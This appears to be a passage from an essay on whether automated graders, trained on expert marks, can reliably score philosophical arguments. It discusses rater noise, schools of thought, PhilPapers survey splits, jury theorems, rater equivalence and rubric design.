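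To avoid missing schools, a researcher should look at the second factor even if the panel passes. If raters with the same training or theoretical views have similar values on it, that factor probably represents a school. The researcher can also remove severity, then group raters whose remaining preferences are similar. Clustering programs will find groups even in random numbers, so the researcher should test the grouping on new essays. If the schools are real, a rater's marks on those essays will correlate more highly with marks from the same group than with marks from the other group. Over 25 essays, a correlation has a standard error of up to 0.2, so telling 0.5 from 0.3 takes either far more essays or many raters in each group.

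### How philosophers divide

Philosophers hold rival theories. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 1,785 professional philosophers answered up to 100 questions. The table compares some of their answers with those of the 931 who answered the first survey in 2009. The percentages include people who said they only leaned towards a view, and the remaining respondents gave some other answer.

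| Question | Answers | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Compatible | 59% | 59% |
| Are there moral facts? | Realism / anti-realism | 56% / 28% | 62% / 26% |
| Is the mind physical? | Physical / not physical | 56% / 27% | 52% / 32% |
| Do abstract objects exist? | Platonism / nominalism | 39% / 38% | 38% / 42% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes / one box | 31% / 21% | 39% / 31% |
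| Does God exist? | Atheism / theism | 73% / 15% | 67% / 19% |

In Newcomb's problem, you choose whether to take one box or both after a reliable predictor has acted on a prediction of your choice. Support for both answers rose, mainly because more people took a side. Among those who did, the share favouring two boxes fell only from 60% to 56%.

The splits barely changed in eleven years, so they probably don't consist mostly of passing confusion. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2020 survey invited philosophers from many more departments and let them accept more than one answer. The totals could also have stayed stable while many individual philosophers changed their minds in opposite directions.

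Philosophers' views on different questions are also correlated. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) applied factor analysis to the 2009 survey and concluded that a few underlying components predicted much of the variation in people's views. We would expect this if philosophers belonged to schools, or at least to broad camps.

The proportions can also change a lot depending on how a panel is recruited. In 2009, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 15% of all respondents. Someone who wanted experts to mark essays about God could reasonably recruit either the specialists or a cross-section of the profession. If philosophers gave higher marks to conclusions they shared, the two panels might rank the essays in opposite orders, as in the two-school example.

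But the surveys measure which conclusions philosophers accept, not how they mark arguments. A philosopher who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem can still admire a good argument for taking one. Cooper and colleagues' raters traced only some of their large disagreements to whether a line of argument worked. If that is typical, philosophers may disagree much less about an argument's mark than about its conclusion.

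No published study appears to have had a sizeable group of professional philosophers mark the same arguments twice. Cooper and colleagues' dataset is no substitute, because one person supplied nearly all the ratings. The Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier 4* (2023) records a workshop where philosophy teachers independently ranked scripts on whether knowledge harms sensibility, but there were only four scripts. So nobody knows how much of philosophers' disagreement about arguments comes from occasion noise, personal taste or schools of thought.

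### What majority labels discard

Language processing researchers who ask people to label text usually collect a few labels per item and keep the majority label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this throws away information. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, which may arise because a text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree or several answers are correct. She excludes errors, such as slips of attention. One study she cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

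Plank complains that even researchers who train models on the full range of labels usually test them against a single correct one. Suppose six out of ten experts call an argument valid. One model gives "valid" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both choose the majority label, so they have the same accuracy. Cross-entropy, which compares the predicted probabilities with the whole distribution of labels, gives the first model an error of 0.67 and the second 1.85, because the second has learned which answer is more popular but not that four in ten experts reject it.

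Plank acknowledges that distinguishing variation from error remains an important challenge. The distribution of labels is not enough to tell them apart, since a 60–40 split may come from two schools of thought or from ten experts guessing at a difficult question. If the experts labelled the item again, those who belonged to a school would mostly repeat their answers, while those who had guessed would often change them.

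A few labels per item give a poor measure of how experts are split. If a profession divides 60–40 on a question, a panel of three randomly chosen experts will be unanimous 28% of the time. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations based on real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and similar qualities. The simulations varied the number of items and raters per item to see which combinations could reliably tell two models apart. Adding items usually helped more than adding raters when models were tested against the majority label, but testing them against the full range of opinion required more raters per item, often more than ten rather than the usual one to five.

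An alternative is to predict each annotator's labels separately. *QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) represents each annotator by a small set of learned numbers, which determines the parts of an image or video that the model emphasises when it predicts that person's label. These representations influence one another during training, so the model can use similar annotators' labels to fill in for someone who has labelled little. To train it, the researchers collected ten people's ratings of how happy, safe or orderly the places in 4,300 street images seemed, and 13 people's emotion labels for 5,207 video clips. They report that the method predicts individual annotators' labels better than earlier methods, and that the predictions help to estimate the consensus.

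A model of this kind could also measure rater patterns without repeat marking, because it can't learn occasion noise. If a model of one philosopher predicts her marks on new essays better than a model of the whole panel does, even after correcting for severity, the difference must come from something stable in how she marks. The estimate would probably be too low, because the model will miss any preference it can't detect in the text.

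Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, knew of no essay-scoring system that had learned from individual examiners' marks for separate qualities, such as organisation and grammar, instead of from the examiners' combined score. She proposes to build one. Two essays can have the same average score even if examiners agree about one and disagree sharply about the other, and existing systems treat both averages as equally trustworthy during training. She plans to preserve the disagreement and use it to estimate how confident the system should be. She has access to four collections of essays with the original marks, in which 2 to 80 people marked each essay.

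Results from other tasks give some reason for optimism. Gaudeau cites a 2022 comparison by Davani and colleagues, in which a model that predicted each annotator's labels separately did better on hate speech and emotion than one trained on combined labels. In 2021, Akhtar and colleagues divided annotators of hate speech into two groups according to how their labels diverged, then trained a classifier on each group. Together, the two classifiers outperformed the best earlier systems. If philosophers' marks fell into two schools, the same approach would produce one grader that gave the essays in the opening example an 8 and a 3, and another that gave them a 3 and an 8.

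## The argument over contested questions: what a grader could be reliable about

Goldberg proposed modelling experts for cases where the outcome often stays unknown. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre has to judge from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and only sometimes hears what happened next. Where diagnoses are later confirmed, a formula fitted to them does better than a model of the expert. Goldberg argued that if models do better than their experts where researchers know the outcomes, "it is reasonable to assume that this same result would be obtained" where they don't.

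Each caller either attempts suicide or doesn't, even if the centre never finds out. The model is therefore either more accurate than the psychologist or less, and better records would show which. Better records would not help in grading an argument for moral realism, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact to record. The lens model equation requires outcome data. Without it, a researcher can still calculate how closely a philosopher follows a fixed weighting, but can't calculate the philosopher's validity or the model's to compare them.

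Goldberg's reason for expecting the model to outperform the experts still applies in part, because philosophers have lapses too, and a model fitted to many of their marks will average those lapses out. Whether this makes the marks better depends on what they should match, which could be the truth about an argument, the prevailing opinion of experts, each expert's own considered opinion, or the standard of a particular school.

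### A truth that pooling approaches

Many philosophers believe that contested questions have correct answers, even though nobody can yet prove them. If they are right, a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives some reason to trust a panel. Suppose an odd number of experts, n, vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a critique refutes its target. The theorem has two conditions:

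- Competence: each expert has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one expert is right has no bearing on whether the others are.

The majority is right whenever more than half of the votes are correct, so

chance that the majority is right = sum of [n! / (h!(n − h)!)] × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ for every h greater than n/2

Under these conditions, the chance rises with n and approaches certainty. If p is less than one half, it falls towards zero.

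| Chance that one expert is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

A grader that always gives the verdict it predicts most experts would give behaves like a very large panel, so it would almost always be right in the first row and wrong in the second.

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (Jaksland, 2022) describes how philosophers have used the theorem to defend majority opinion in their own field. Thomas Kelly imagines 50 people who each have a 60% chance of being right and who split 30 to 20. Each of the majority's ten extra votes multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so those odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of over 98%.

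This argument would also settle questions that almost everyone considers open. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, reports that 62% of the 1,703 philosophers who gave an opinion in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, and synthetic ones. By Kelly's calculation, that surplus of about 400 votes would close the question. Since hardly anyone thinks it is closed, at least one of the conditions presumably fails.

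Carey and Matheson, two of the critics Jaksland discusses, doubt that philosophers form their views independently, because they often share a school, classes or an adviser. Smith is less worried about this, since philosophers rarely adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it. She instead doubts their competence. Psychologists have found that people gather and weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe, and that more intelligent people are no less prone to this "myside bias". A philosopher's chance of reaching the right answer therefore depends heavily on whether she started with it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that most of his generation at Oxford accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most of those who studied at Harvard did not.

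To know whether a group is competent, we would have to know whether most of its members started with the right answer, which requires knowing the answer ourselves. Smith concludes that, for most questions, agreement among philosophers gives no reason to believe what they agree on. Her argument shows that we have no good evidence that competence is above one half, but not that it is lower.

Jaksland assumes that philosophers are competent and asks how much their votes can depend on one another before a majority loses its guaranteed advantage over one philosopher. Philosophers mostly share the same evidence, so he supposes that even an ideal interpreter of it would be right only 85% of the time. A single philosopher agrees with this interpreter 78.5% of the time and is right about 70% of the time. If philosophers' readings were otherwise independent, the majority of a large panel would be right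 85% of the time, and no panel could do better. If their votes have an average correlation of 0.1, his formulas guarantee that the majority of a panel of 931 is right at least 73% of the time, whatever the pattern of dependence. At a correlation of about 0.13, the majority is no longer guaranteed to be more reliable than one philosopher, though it might still be.

Jaksland found no published estimate of this correlation. He suggests measuring how often pairs of philosophers agree across many questions, but frequent agreement could mean that both are usually right or that both make the same mistakes. He can also assume competence more safely than the developer of a grader, to whom nobody has granted it. Jaksland's opponents grant that philosophers are fairly reliable when they argue that disagreement should make philosophers give up beliefs that were reasonable until then.

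Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind. The two conditions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely right than wrong, also conflict. Dietrich and Spiekermann's longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Jury Theorems*, explains that votes become independent only when we hold fixed everything that influences the voters jointly, such as a misleading thought experiment they have all read. But when such a misleading influence is present, each voter may be more likely wrong than right.

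The encyclopedia entry therefore replaces competence with a weaker condition. Experts may have a 40% chance of being right on some questions, as long as questions where they have a 60% chance are at least as common. The same must hold for 30% and 70%, and for every other pair equally far from 50%. Larger groups then do better, though they don't become infallible. Even this condition fails in the earlier example of tempting fallacies, where a large majority was right less often than a single expert.

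Averaging numerical marks requires less. In the example of two schools, 60% of experts give an essay an 8 and the rest give it a 3, so the average is 6. If the essay deserves an 8, the average has a squared error of 4, while a randomly chosen expert's mark has an expected squared error of 10. If it deserves a 3, the errors are 9 and 15. The average does better in both cases, and always will by this measure, because the experts' errors partly offset each other. But it can still rank two essays in the wrong order, which matters more when a developer uses the scores to decide which of two arguments to reward.

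Averaging experts' opinions may also give too little confidence. Suppose two experts each think there is a 70% chance that an argument is invalid, for unrelated reasons, and that valid and invalid were equally likely beforehand. Together, their reasons give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, that it is invalid. That is a probability of 84%, but the average of their opinions is still 70%. Lahno's *Challenging the Majority Rule* cites Dietrich and List's (2014) argument that averaging opinions is suboptimal for finding the truth. If both experts had relied on the same objection, 70% would be about right, so the best way to pool opinions depends on why the experts hold them.

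### A claim only about expert opinion

A developer can avoid these disputes by claiming only that the grader predicts the answers of a stated population of experts better than one of those experts would. The developer can test this claim against the answers of held-out experts, even if the question has no correct answer.

Resnick and colleagues provide a theory for such tests. Researchers commonly score a classifier against the majority vote of several raters, and the paper argues that this is unjustified when either of two properties is absent:

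- Objectivity: each item has an objectively correct label, so disagreement among raters is noise.
- Equanimity: a mistake does the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline.

A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether or not it was easy to see, so equanimity holds from the patient's point of view. It may not hold for the hospital, which could be in more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for one that 60% would have caught.

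When either property is absent, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. This estimates how often the classifier would agree with a randomly chosen person. Scoring against a majority vote exaggerates small majorities. If 60% of experts would call each argument in a set valid, a grader that always says "valid" would agree with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, but it would get a perfect score against the majority vote of a large panel.

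Two graders can rank differently when scored against the experts' majority vote than when scored against individual experts. Suppose 90% of experts would accept each of four arguments and 55% would accept each of six others. One grader accepts the four and rejects the six, while a second grader does the opposite. The second grader matches the majority on six of the ten arguments and the first on only four, but the first agrees with individual experts 63% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the second.

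| | Score against the majority | Average score against one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the four clear arguments | 40% | 63% |
| Accepts only the six divisive arguments | 60% | 37% |

The majority vote favours the grader that rejects every argument that nearly all experts accept.

The same kind of test gives a classifier's rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgment predicts another rater's labels as well as the classifier does. Researchers score the classifier and panels of increasing size against a rater who was not on the panel, and interpolate between panel sizes. A classifier that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments had a rater equivalence of 4.2 before calibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, and 7.6 after. For a classifier that predicted whether people would find news events credible, the figure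 was only 0.48.

In a third case, people chose between pairs of images that Reddit users had already voted on. Most images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet the difference in votes predicted which image someone would prefer only as well as 2.4 raters did. That figure depends on combining the raters' labels well. When the researchers used the raw share of raters who preferred an image as its probability, the figure rose to 11.4, because a single rater's choice then counts as a probability of 0 or 100%. A developer could make a grader look impressive by comparing it with a panel whose labels were badly combined.

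Scoring against one expert at a time doesn't by itself protect a minority school. Under squared error, a grader that gives the compromise mark of 6 in the two-school example still scores better than one that gives an 8 or a 3. To represent both schools, the grader would have to predict the whole distribution of marks, and the test would have to score that prediction.

Someone who wants the truth about philosophy may find all this irrelevant, because a grader that follows the consensus will undervalue good arguments for unpopular views. A developer can reply that predictions of expert opinion are still useful, as long as people present them as nothing more and know which experts they describe.

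But the prediction may not stay accurate. Resnick and colleagues warn of a "fixed environment fallacy", the assumption that items and raters will stay the same after people start using a classifier. If philosophers regularly read arguments written by models that were trained on a grader's scores, their opinions may move towards those scores. Their later agreement with the grader would then be weaker evidence that it had judged well.

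The theory is less useful to people who believe in a philosophical truth. If correct labels exist but nobody has them, and mistakes on subtle items are as bad as mistakes on obvious ones, Resnick and colleagues find no justified way to score a classifier against people. Suppose the experts' labels are correct 90% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with 90% of those labels. A grader that copied all the experts' mistakes and added as many of its own would also agree with 90%, but it would be right only 80% of the time.

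They consider this situation uncommon, because a truth that nobody can observe usually turns out to be subjective. But philosophers who believe that contested questions have answers would say they are in exactly this situation.

### What an expert would say on reflection

An expert's own considered opinion can serve as the standard, even when there is no outside truth to compare against. If a philosopher gives an essay a 4 after a long day but would give it a 6 after careful thought, the 4 was a mistake by her own standard. Resnick and colleagues similarly distinguish the label a rater reports from the rater's true judgment. Their main theory assumes the two are the same, and they acknowledge that carelessness could bias the results. They also describe work by Gordon and colleagues (2021), who treat each observed rating as a noisy sign of what that rater really thinks and estimate the underlying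 opinion from the whole table of ratings.

Goldberg's inference is easiest to defend with this target, because the missing outcomes can be collected. A developer could pick essays on which the grader's score and the philosopher's first mark differ widely, and ask her to mark them again slowly. She shouldn't see either score beforehand, because she might defer to the grader's. The developer could then count how often the grader's score was closer to her second mark than her first mark was. The raters of philosophical critiques changed their first marks considerably when they checked them, so a grader would have room to do better than a first mark.

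However, a model of her marks will also copy any habit that she would reject if she noticed it. A developer can reduce this problem by training the grader on marks she has reconsidered. These take longer to produce and aren't needed just to remove random lapses, but they are worth the extra time if careful thought changes her marks in a consistent direction.

Reflection might also make a philosopher's opinions worse. Smith cites some evidence that intelligent people are better at finding justifications for what they already believe, so further thought could leave her more attached to a mistaken view. That matters to someone who wants the truth, but a grader meant only to match her considered opinion would still be correct to copy the mistake.

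### A separate verdict for each school

Some differences between experts will remain after any amount of reflection. If they come from different legitimate standards, averaging the experts' marks produces a mark that follows no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a related point about elections. We can't say what a correct result would be until somebody settles whether voters are choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "How good is this argument?" may be ambiguous in the same way. Within one school the question is clearer, and averaging can still remove individual members' lapses and personal tastes.

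A developer could produce such verdicts with "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues (2022) that Resnick and colleagues describe. It models each annotator separately and then assembles a simulated jury for each new item. The developer chooses who sits on the jury, so one grader could give the verdict of twelve members of school A and then that of twelve members of school B.

The developer would first have to know which raters belong to which school. Goldberg quotes a suggestion by James Naylor and colleagues to group raters by correlating models of their judgments instead of their actual ratings. The models leave out each rater's inconsistency, so two members of a school whose marks agree only moderately may have nearly identical models.

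Methods that weight raters by their estimated accuracy work against this aim. Suppose seven members of school A and three members of school B judge whether each of many arguments succeeds. The schools' standards give the same verdict on 70% of the arguments and opposite verdicts on the rest. Everyone is equally careful and follows their own school's standard 95% of the time.

With seven votes to three, the estimated answer key will almost always match school A's standard. Members of school A then appear to be 95% accurate, while members of school B match the key on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 of the arguments, or 68%. A vote's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 2.9 for a member of school A and 0.75 for a member of school B, so each dissenter counts about a quarter as much as a member of school A. If the developer had recruited three members of school A and seven of school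 B, the competence ratings would be reversed without anyone changing an answer.

This weighting helps if school A is right and hurts if school B is, and agreement with the majority can't tell us which.

Reporting a verdict for every school of thought requires deciding what counts as a school. Any group with a stable, shared habit would qualify statistically, including markers who all fall for the same fallacy. The data can show that a difference is stable, but people have to decide whether it is legitimate. Averaging makes this decision implicitly, because it weights each view by its share of the markers who happened to be recruited, and nobody has to defend those weights.

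If a developer prompts a language model to mark as a Kantian would without collecting any marks from Kantians, the model may misrepresent how they mark. Resnick and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that language models misrepresent marginalised groups, giving answers closer to outsiders' stereotypes than to what members think. Models may represent philosophical schools more accurately, since their members publish so much, but a developer should check the model's marks against those of real members, for instance by calculating rater equivalence within each school. Reinforcement learning also needs a single reward in the end, so someone must choose a school or find something the schools agree on.

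### Splitting the rubric

One way to find common ground is to grade only the parts of an essay that seem not to depend on its thesis, such as whether the conclusion follows, how clear the writing is and how well the author handles objections. Smith distinguishes skill at philosophy from the probability of reaching right answers, since people can defend false claims skillfully. A grader might judge the skill reliably even if nobody can judge the answers.

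Validity is the most promising part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, where the correct answer depends on logical facts. Developers can therefore write some arguments they know are valid and others with deliberate fallacies, then measure how often the experts and the grader judge them correctly. Goldberg's inference could then start from known outcomes.

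Essays seldom state all their premises, however. An essay might argue, "Lying to the patient would make everyone happier, so the doctor should lie." A utilitarian may add the missing premise, that we should do whatever makes people happiest, without noticing that it is missing. A Kantian is more likely to see a gap in the reasoning. They may therefore disagree about whether the argument is valid, even though both know what validity means. The developer could have someone write out every premise before the experts judge validity, which would move this disagreement to the premises. Some disagreement about validity would remain, because a minority of philosophers reject parts of classical logic.

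Clarity seems less tied to theories, but readers trained in a tradition find its vocabulary easier. An essay's clarity also depends only on how well readers understand it, so the grader could only claim to predict how well a stated group of readers would understand it.

The treatment of objections is the hardest part to separate from the thesis. Experts can probably agree on whether an essay mentions a particular objection, but their judgment of whether the objection was important and the reply good enough may depend on the theory they hold. Smith describes a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty assessed two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view significantly more convincing. The experiment doesn't tell us how much philosophers' views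 would influence their marking of essays.

Smith suggests that people seldom start with strong convictions about narrow technical questions, such as whether a particular version of utilitarianism is consistent, so agreement on these might mean more than agreement on whether utilitarianism is true. But she warns that philosophers can become attached to technical positions early in their training, and that convictions about larger questions can enter technical arguments as premises.

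A developer can test each part of the rubric by having members of rival schools mark the same essays. If marks for validity correlate as highly between schools as within them, one grader can mark validity for both. A sharper test would use pairs of arguments with the same logical form, one with a conclusion that school A likes and one with a conclusion it dislikes. If school A's marks for validity change with the conclusion, its members are partly marking whether they like the conclusion.

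Even when experts mark each part of a question well, their marks may not combine into a sensible overall judgment. This could happen, for example, when three experts judge whether an argument's premises are true and whether its inference is valid, and call the argument sound only if both hold.

| | Premises true? | Inference valid? | Argument sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
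| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every expert is consistent, but the majority's verdicts contradict each other. *Collective Wisdom* calls this the "coherence challenge" and distinguishes it from the "correspondence challenge" that the jury theorem addresses. According to the essay, research on coherence has produced so many negative results that collective wisdom can seem impossible, but its own conclusion is more moderate.

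Average marks avoid the contradiction if every expert calculates the overall mark as the same weighted sum of the parts. But one invalid step can ruin an otherwise excellent argument, and a weighted sum can't represent that. Schools may also agree on every part and still disagree about how much each should count. A developer can leave that disagreement unresolved by reporting the parts separately, but has to resolve it to turn them into a reward.

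### Which gains carry over

The table compares a grader's score with a single expert's first mark. Each row shows the result if the grader has removed one component of that mark, by averaging or otherwise. Each column is a different view of what the score should match. "Personal taste" means the part of a rater's pattern that no school shares. In the first column, the gains from averaging are reductions in expected squared error.

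| What the grader removes | The truth | The expert consensus | Each expert's considered opinion | Each school's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Severity | Gain | Gain | Loss if the expert stands by it | Gain within a school; loss if it erases a difference between schools |
| Personal taste | Gain on average; loss where the dissenter is right | Gain | Loss if the expert would defend it | Gain |
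| Differences between schools | Gain on average; loss compared with the school that is right | Gain, but only for the population sampled | Loss | Loss |
| Error that all experts share | Gain, but requires information from outside the marks | Loss, because the consensus includes it | Gain if the expert would reject it on reflection | Gain if it violates the school's own standard |
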